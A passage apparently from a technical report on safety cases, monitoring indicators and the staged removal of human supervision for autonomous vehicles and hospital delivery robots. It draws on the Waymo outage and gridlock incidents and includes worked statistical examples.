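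Dropping trivial scrapes makes the data easier to compare with human crashes, but the mileage is still missing. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles their systems drive. For each crash, it also wants them to record whether the system was outside its ODD, whether something had failed, whether the vehicle was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, and whether it had remote help.

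These additions would help investigators find the cause. If ten cars hit barriers while outside their ODDs, the developer needs to improve detection of the ODD boundary, but if they were inside, the safety case makes a false claim about driving there. The expanded order would still miss events without a crash, such as most of Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes.

The UN rules go further. According to Consumer Reports, they call for prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. Manufacturers must also investigate safety-relevant events and use what they learn to update their list of hazards, so reporting becomes part of the safety case.

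### One claim, one measure, one threshold

A safety performance indicator is a quantity a company monitors in service to test whether a claim in its safety case still holds. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries, while a leading indicator counts events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses. TRL, a British transport research company, has proposed that the regulator set minimum monitoring requirements and the manufacturer add any other monitoring needed to support its own safety arguments.

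An October paper from the European Commission tested possible indicators on a database of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The first score means that, given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, distance ranks the crash as riskier 88% of the time. This accuracy is useful for sorting video, but because crashes are rare, most alarms could still be false. The drivers in the database were human, so a developer should check that the indicators are also linked to crashes when its own system is driving.

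The hospital can start from the existing claim in its safety argument that the software misses at most 0.1% of the people who step into a robot's path. At that rate, the hospital would expect 20 collisions a year, or five a quarter. The indicator is the number of these collisions per quarter. Pressure sensors in the bumpers record them without relying on the software that failed to detect the person. Staff review the video to exclude cases where someone walked into a stationary robot.

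The count varies by chance, so a threshold of six would raise alarms constantly. The hospital and the developer could agree on two thresholds before the robots start work.

| Collisions in a quarter | Chance if the true rate is five | Chance if it has doubled to ten | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% | 78% | Compare collisions by ward, time of day and software version within a week |
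| 10 or more | 3% | 54% | Cut all robots to 0.5 m/s the same day, mark the claim as unsupported and tell the hospital's safety board |

The lower threshold would trigger a needless investigation about once every two years, and the upper threshold would trigger a needless slowdown about once every eight years. If the collision rate doubled, the upper threshold would detect the change within two quarters 79% of the time. A tighter threshold would detect it sooner but produce more false alarms, which the hospital may prefer if a slowdown causes little disruption.

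After a breach of the upper threshold, the robots stay slow until the developer has explained the collisions. An update may have made detection worse, in which case staff can restore the old version. Or the detector may work as well as before, but a new clinic has doubled the number of people stepping out. The claim about the miss rate would still be true, but the hospital would have twice as many collisions as it accepted, so the developer would need to change the robots' routes or speed. The developer can distinguish these causes by counting step-outs on ceiling cameras.

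The thresholds should be fixed in advance because people find reasons to excuse a bad quarter once they have seen it. Some events shouldn't wait for a quarterly count. If a robot breaks a patient's hip, the hospital should stop the robots on that ward at once and investigate, even if it is the first collision of the year.

### Rules for robots off the road

No UN vehicle rule covers the hospital robot. Regulation No. 185 applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and quadricycles. A status report for the June session concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots may need their own vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That category would probably cover robots on streets and pavements but not robots in hospital corridors.

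ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the cells they work in. It suits an arm in a factory, where the employer trains the people nearby, but it excludes service robots in places open to the public, such as hospital wards. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, is a closer fit for those robots. It covers mobile servant robots that fetch and carry things, and it requires a risk assessment, protective measures and instructions for use. Neither standard requires an ODD or a safety case by name.

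The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and, unlike the voluntary ISO standards, is legally binding. The manufacturer must assess a machine's risks under its intended use and foreseeable misuse, keep a technical file and declare that the machine complies. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also provides for a function that lets a supervisor receive information remotely and stop the machine or send it to a safe position.

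A statement of intended use partly overlaps with an ODD but leaves out limits that the robot could monitor. "Transporting medicines in hospitals", for example, sets no limit on light, slope or crowding. A technical file holds much of the evidence that a safety case would use, but it can list 40 hazards with a protective measure for each and still contain no argument that the robot is acceptably safe overall. Readers then have no overall claim to challenge when two hazards combine.

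The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that includes a network that stops learning before sale. If the hospital robot's protective stop relies on a laser scanner wired to the brakes, its developer can probably avoid the question.

The United States has no federal workplace standard specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, but that duty doesn't extend to patients. An American hospital that wants a safety case will mostly have to ask for one in the purchase contract. The contract could name UL 4600 and also require the ODD, the open defeaters and the quarterly indicators.

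### Safety cases or fixed tests

A fixed test gives every manufacturer the same task, so anyone can compare the results. If three robots each meet 50 people stepping out of the same doorway, the hospital can rank the robots by their results. It can't easily rank three safety cases with different ODDs, claims and thresholds. Fixed tests also apply to all designs in the same way, which helps with end-to-end systems, because a tester can see whether the car stops without knowing how the system made the decision.

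A short list of tests covers little, and developers can tune their systems to it. A system that fails in 5% of situations like those on the list would still pass all 20 of 20 independent tests 36% of the time. The tests can also neglect the people most at risk. ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, complained that the tests in the draft EU rules mainly involved other vehicles, although the rules allowed driving in cities full of pedestrians and cyclists.

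A developer can extend a safety case to a new ODD and use it to cover hazards that no test author anticipated. But the authority sees mostly what the developer chose to measure. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, the safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough.

Under mutual recognition, if one country's authority accepts a weak safety argument, the other members of the 1958 agreement have to accept the vehicle too. A manufacturer therefore has an incentive to apply where the assessors are least demanding. When Switzerland raised the question during the drafting, Britain answered that the rules on an authority's competence apply only to countries that grant approvals, not to those that merely receive them. The UN forum has set up workshops where authorities can compare how they apply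 the rules, which should help, although the workshops can't overturn a weak approval.

An authority can depend less on the developer, without repeating all of the developer's work, by rerunning a random sample of its tests. If a safety case rests on 500 test results and 10% of them are wrong in ways that a rerun would reveal, rerunning 30 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the wrong results. The authority should choose the sample itself and not announce it beforehand. Rerunning tests wouldn't reveal a missing hazard, so the authority also needs people who look for what the developer left out.

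Regulators would do better to require both a safety case and a small set of common tests, as the EU does when it combines an audit with tests. The tests set a minimum that every system must meet, however persuasive its safety case, and the safety case covers the rest of the ODD. For the hospital robots, the common tests might include stopping for a person with a walking frame, braking on the steepest permitted ramp and releasing a trapped sleeve. A robot should have to pass all of them before its maker can present a safety case.

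## What evidence long unattended operation needs

The tests and safety cases that regulators examine mostly cover a machine in good condition with its support staff on duty. Over months of operation, scanners get dirty, brakes wear down, and one power cut can leave every robot needing help at once. People nearby deal with many of these problems, often without recording them, so a developer has to find out what those people do before removing them.

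### Three kinds of supervision

A machine can operate with nobody on board, nobody on site, or nobody watching it continuously. Each of these removes a different human function. A hospital robot has no seat, so its equivalent of a person on board is an attendant walking beside it.

| Change | What the person did | Evidence that has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on board | Saw danger and stopped the machine at once | How often those stops prevented harm, and tests of the machine's own stopping |
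| Nobody on site | Freed, cleaned, restarted or moved the machine | How often it needs hands, how long they take to arrive, and what it blocks meanwhile |
| Nobody watching continuously | Noticed problems that the machine didn't report | The share of problems that the machine reports itself, checked against another record |

Waymo's driverless cars operate without any of the three. Remote staff answer questions that the cars send, and a roadside team drives out when a car can't continue. But when that team is far away, someone else has to do the on-site work. At a city hearing in March 2026, the head of San Francisco's emergency department said her responders had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to The Voice of San Francisco. A hospital would be similarly tempted to rely on its nurses, because they are already on the wards. But a nurse counts as on-site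 support only if she knows how to release the brakes and can leave her patient to do it.

The third function is the hardest to measure, because a robot's log can't list problems the robot failed to detect. Suppose the hospital pays people to watch video from 10 robots for a month, and they record 200 problems. The robots reported 190 but not the other 10, which included a bandage caught in a wheel and a container sitting crooked in the gripper. At that rate, a fleet of 100 would have about 1,200 unreported problems a year, and with nobody watching, each would last until it caused trouble or somebody happened to see it.

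Long tasks make silent problems worse. Kim and colleagues describe how a small early error in a manipulation task can go unnoticed until a later contact with an object. A robot that grips a container badly in the pharmacy may not drop it until it brakes on the ward ten minutes later. An attendant would probably have straightened the container at the start and thought no more about it.

### Faults that stay hidden between checks

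Some protections act only in an emergency, so they can fail without anybody noticing. If the laser scanner wired to the hospital robot's brakes stops working, the robot still drives normally, but the scanner won't trigger the brakes if the main software fails to detect someone.

If such faults occur at a rate λ and somebody checks the scanner every T hours, the chance of a fault during one interval is about λT, provided that λT is small. On average, the fault occurs halfway through the interval and lasts T/2 hours until the next check. The share of time without protection is therefore about λT × (T/2) ÷ T, or λT/2.

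If the scanner has one fault per 100,000 hours, it is unavailable 0.5% of the time when checked every 1,000 hours and 0.012% of the time when checked daily. These are clock hours, because the scanner can also fail while the robot is parked. If the software fails to detect 20 people a year and a working scanner would catch all of them, there would be one collision every 10 years with checks every 1,000 hours and about one every 400 years with daily checks.

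That calculation assumes the check finds every fault. Suppose the robot drives towards a padded post at its charging dock each morning, and the scanner has to stop it. This check finds a dead scanner but might not find one that no longer detects dark clothing. If the daily check misses a tenth of faults, and nobody tests the scanner fully during the robot's five-year life, the missed faults alone make the protection unavailable 2.2% of the time. The fleet would then have a collision about every two years. One full test a year reduces the unavailability to about 0.4%, so a developer who already checks daily gains far more from a more thorough test than from a second check each day.

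The checks also produce evidence about λ. A hundred scanners run for 876,000 clock hours a year, so the hospital should find about nine faults a year. If it finds 30, the fault rate assumed in the safety case is less than a third of the true rate.

### Wear, dirt and slow change

The formula gives a new scanner and an old one the same chance of failing, but parts wear out. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor drift and worn actuators (the motors and joints that move a robot) among the changes that can turn a reasonable command into an unsafe movement. The survey doesn't say how fast sensors drift or actuators wear, so a developer has to measure both rates on its own machine.

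Suppose cleaning spray leaves a film on the robot's camera that shortens the distance at which it recognises a person by 1% a week. Nobody would notice the change from one week to the next, but the distance would halve in 69 weeks. If the robot photographed a marked board at its dock each time it charged, software could compare today's image with the one from the first day.

To learn about wear in advance, the developer could run five robots for 6,000 hours a year, three times as long as the others. After a year, their brakes and joints would have three years' wear, and the developer could take the five robots apart and set service dates for the rest of the fleet. This works for wear that depends on use, but less well for rubber and batteries, which also age while the robot is parked.

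The robots' surroundings in the hospital also change. Wards move, new furniture narrows a corridor, and staff who once stepped aside for the robots stop doing so. These changes make the earlier tests out of date even when no part of the robot has aged, so someone has to repeat the building survey at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Remote assistance has a limited capacity

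When nobody is on site, a robot that can't decide what to do asks a remote helper. Suppose each of the 100 robots asks once every two hours on average, and each request takes an average of three minutes. That is 50 requests and 150 minutes of work an hour, so 2.5 helpers are busy on average. The hospital needs more helpers than that because requests don't arrive evenly. A standard queueing formula gives the waits below, assuming that requests are independent and vary in length.

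| Helpers on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 4.2 minutes |
| 4 | 32% | 38 seconds |
| 5 | 13% | 9 seconds |

Five helpers are twice as many as the average workload requires. But if a power failure made all 100 robots request help at once, five helpers would need an hour to answer them, and the last robots would wait 57 minutes. To start on every request within three minutes, the hospital would need 50 helpers, 20 times as many as the average workload requires.

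A continuing disruption is worse than a single burst. If each robot needs help after every 10 minutes of movement, the five helpers can still answer only 100 requests an hour, or one per robot. Each robot then moves for 10 minutes, waits for 47 and gets help for three. At any moment, about 78 of the 100 robots are waiting for help.

Hiring enough helpers for the worst hour would be very expensive, so the developer also has to reduce the demand for help. A helper could give one answer that applies to every robot in the building. The robots could park out of the way before asking for help, and the system could prioritize a robot blocking a lift over one in a recess. The safety case should show that the queue stays short when many robots have the same problem, which an average from ordinary days can't show.

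### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for the reply.

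Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to rise far above their usual number. Answers came late, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back.

The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which the regulator defines as stops where a car can't proceed without outside help. Cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest, about 60. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, since Waymo's count also includes traffic jams and other causes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. Even if all 829 cars had been in the area for the full 11 hours, the average car would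 have made one such stop every 5.7 hours.

The city's account is harsher. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. They spent most of one 53-minute call on hold.

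The agency admits that its records can't separate the harm the cars did from the harm of the outage, but the records do cast doubt on Waymo's account of a trouble-free afternoon. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Ending new rides did little to reduce the demand for help straight away, because cars with passengers were finishing their trips and the others had to travel to a parking place or depot.

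Waymo's defence is that the system worked for most crossings. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the outage, the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. That is believable, and it shows how evidence can become outdated as a fleet grows. A small outage with a few dozen cars tests whether an assistant gives the right answer, but not whether there are enough assistants.

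About 70 people in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines did this work, according to testimony at the March hearing. Even if all of them had been on duty and serving only San Francisco, each would have had 12 cars in the area to cover. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars or a date by which it would have more capacity.

The outage may also have weakened the connection between the cars and the people meant to help them. According to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, a Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on "local connectivity" delayed some confirmations. If so, the outage both increased the number of requests and slowed the answers, and more staff couldn't have fixed the connection delays.

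Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so the cars there need fewer confirmations. Marking the region is probably the better remedy, because one human decision replaces hundreds. But it removes a check, and the safety case has to show that the check was seldom needed. If assistants used to answer "don't go" once in 1,000 requests, then 7,000 crossings without confirmation could include seven bad ones. Waymo's logs should contain the actual rate of "don't go" answers, but it isn't in the filing.

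Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed to pictures of this and noted that clearing the cars may mean moving particular ones first. An assistant who sees one car at a time can't easily work out which ones.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and took responsibility for the communication failures. In its filing, however, it argued that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's current rulemaking. That position is hard to maintain after a 40-minute ambulance delay. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025) that the outage was not an edge case because California often loses power. Koopman recommended that Waymo invite city officials to mock disaster drills.

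### The Fourth of July gridlock

Waymo's cars got stuck in large numbers again on 4 July 2026, this time in traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. The number is uncertain, because ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of stranded cars and SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reported around a dozen. Nobody reported an injury.

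Waymo confirmed to NBC Palm Springs that some of its cars ran out of battery power while idling (*Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July*, 2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a newspaper report that other robotaxis lined up behind one disabled car instead of driving round it. Human drivers behind them slowly realised the line wasn't moving and overtook the cars one by one.

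Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a reply to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, also blamed unplanned road closures. It said its roadside team had worked with the city's emergency operations centre to clear the cars quickly. SFCTA's *Executive Director's Report* (2026) says Mayor Daniel Lurie complained that the cars had obstructed traffic even though the city and Waymo had coordinated in advance. Both accounts can be true, because a plan made for one set of closures is of little use when the police close different roads.

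Waymo had fixed the trigger of the December stoppage by marking blackouts on the map, but that did not help when a crowd had much the same effect, leaving cars standing in traffic until someone came for them. Both events required clearing many stopped machines at once, so a developer should also test this, whatever the cause.

The flat batteries show that a stopped machine's condition changes over time. A stopped car can still pull over when a gap opens, but once it loses power it needs a tow truck. If a hospital robot stops in a corridor with 60 watt-hours left and its computer and sensors draw 40 watts, a helper has an hour and a half to move it. If the robot switches off everything except its radio and one scanner, and draws 5 watts, the helper has 12 hours. The developer should test this by leaving a robot stopped overnight and then trying to move it remotely.

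### Emergency scenes and hand signals

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the major developers of driverless vehicles about cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke and flashing lights. News Anyway reports that the agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning a weakness in a system where nothing has broken. The agency said emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases" and planned to meet the developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

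San Francisco's fire department says that when a driverless car is in the way, its crews try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so a firefighter can drive the car away. Each failed step delays the crew, so a developer could time the whole sequence in drills and report the slowest results as well as the average.

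Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer a dedicated emergency hotline within 30 seconds and provide two-way communication in each vehicle, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). The hotline rule is easy to check, but it doesn't ensure that a stopped vehicle is moved. A second limit, on the time from the call until the lane is clear, would address what an ambulance crew needs.

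Recall 26E087 covers a Waymo car's crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts from the filing. The car had stopped when an officer directing traffic signaled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer and the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash.

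To test the correction, the developer could hide the officer for two, 10 and 60 seconds after the signal, and pass the car only if it stays put until somebody releases it. But a car that waits indefinitely would become an obstruction if the officer left, so the developer also has to decide when the car may contact a remote assistant, and how that assistant could know what the officer wants.

Remote assistants can also make mistakes, as one did about a school bus in Austin. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA proposes that regulators should know which actions a remote assistant can authorise, how the company logs them, and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. A hospital could adopt the same proposal for its robots. For example, it might allow an assistant to send a robot round a trolley but never past a fire door that has closed.

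### Mayor Lurie's four tests

In a letter of 16 July, Lurie asked California to make operators prove, before they launch or expand driverless services, that their cars can handle major disruptions. News Anyway lists four things he wants operators to demonstrate. They also apply well to a hospital, though the hospital versions in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Lurie's proposal | A version for the hospital fleet |
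|---|---|
| Quickly clear disabled vehicles from active lanes | Staff switch off 20 robots without warning, and the support team clears every lift and fire door within two minutes |
| Reroute during emergencies | A corridor closes on the map, and no robot enters it after one minute |
| Share operating data with local agencies in real time | The hospital's control room sees where each robot is, whether it is stuck and who is responding |
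| Withstand surges in traffic and demand | One hundred requests reach the night-time helpers at once while visitors fill the corridors |

The proposal's main weakness is that it doesn't put a number on "quickly", so a company could pass with almost any result. An operator also can't bring 100,000 people to the waterfront for a test, but it can simulate the traffic and send the simulated requests to its real helpers at their normal staffing. That test would have exposed the December problem fairly cheaply.

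In response to the mayor, Waymo said it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup football matches. Those events are relevant evidence, but Waymo would have to say how many cars were nearby, how often they stopped and for how long. San Francisco's transport agency wants operators to disclose these details and to draw up emergency plans that grow with the fleet. The emergency plans are more important, because doubling a fleet can more than double the wait for help.

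### Demonstrations and counted evidence

How useful a long run without a breakdown is as evidence depends on what was counted. Suppose a company shows a warehouse robot sorting parcels for 200 hours "without stopping". By the zero-event bound, the robot could still need a person up to 1.5 times per 100 hours. That rate would mean up to 3,000 interventions a year in the hospital fleet.

A claim of long unattended operation assumes that nobody helped during the run, but a worker may have picked up a dropped parcel or turned one so that the robot could grip it. A useful report would count every time a person touched the robot, moved something for it, restarted it or answered a query it sent. It would also give the hours that people spent within reach of the robot, because a run inside a fence provides no evidence about injuries to passers-by.

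| | Demonstration | Evidence for unattended operation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The best run | All hours, including runs that ended early |
| Help | "Autonomous" | Every intervention, with its cause and length |
| Harm | No visible accident | Injuries, contacts and blocked routes, with the hours spent near people |
| Version | Often unstated | Software, hardware and maintenance for each period |

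Waymo's public record is much stronger evidence than a demonstration because it covers crashes and injuries over 271.3 million driverless miles. But it doesn't show how much remote help the cars received over those miles. Waymo treats its regular reports of stops as confidential and disclosed the outage figures as an exception. Without the number of stops on an ordinary Saturday, nobody outside the company and its regulators can tell how unusual the 1,593 stops during the outage were.

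Amazon's planned six-month trial of 120 warehouse robots could supply such counts. If each robot works 300 hours a month, the trial would total 216,000 robot-hours, slightly more than the hospital fleet works in a year. Laboratory comparisons of robot policies, such as RoboColosseum, mostly count successes per attempt, so they don't show how long a robot can work before somebody has to step in.

### Removing supervision in stages

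The hospital can remove human functions one at a time, with the watchers last, because only they can count the problems the robots don't report. All the stages and numbers below are invented. The accepted collision rate, taken from the hospital's safety argument, is 20 a year for the whole fleet, or one per 10,000 robot-hours.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Exposure | Stopping rule | Return to |
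|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attendant beside each robot | Mock-ward tests passed and all protections checked | 10 robots, 5,000 hours | Any injury | Mock ward |
| 2. A technician in the building, every robot watched | At most one attendant's stop in 5,000 hours prevented a collision | 20 robots, 10,000 hours | Four collisions | Stage 1 |
| 3. A technician up to 30 minutes away, every robot watched | No stuck robot blocked a lift or fire door for over two minutes | 50 robots, 25,000 hours | Seven collisions, or one delayed emergency team | Stage 2 |
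| 4. Helpers answer requests, nobody watches continuously | No silent problem among the last 300 logged, and the 100-request drill passed | 100 robots, 200,000 hours a year | Ten collisions in a quarter, or one delayed emergency team | Stage 3 |

A serious injury at any stage stops the robots on that ward. In the supervised trial described earlier, attendants prevented six collisions in 5,000 hours. Those robots would stay at stage 1 while the developer fixed the causes, and then start another 5,000 hours.

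The stopping rules would rarely stop a fleet that meets the accepted rate. A fleet exactly at that rate would reach four collisions in stage 2 about 2% of the time, and seven in stage 3 about 1% of the time. The rules are less reliable at detecting unsafe fleets, since a fleet with three times the accepted rate would trigger one of the two rules only about 76% of the time. The three early stages total just 40,000 hours, far too few to support the target for serious injuries without other evidence.

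The plan borrows some principles from published sources. Waymo's safety board can limit a release to a few cars, San Francisco wants plans that match the size of the fleet, and the drills follow Koopman and Lurie. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a scale from T0, where nothing supports a claim of trustworthiness, to T5, where the claim holds through controlled changes over time. Each level applies only to a specified machine, task, environment and division of authority. By that logic, the hospital's robots could reach stage 4 for carrying linen while remaining at stage 2 for opening medicine cupboards.

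The survey also warns that human intervention gives limited protection when people lack the time, information or authority to act. This applies to the return column as well as to the stages. Putting an attendant beside each of the 100 robots would take 100 trained people, whom the hospital will no longer employ. A full return to stage 1 therefore means running 10 robots with attendants and storing the other 90, which would leave porters with about 2,500 extra deliveries a day. The hospital should also rehearse this return for one day before it lets the last watcher go.
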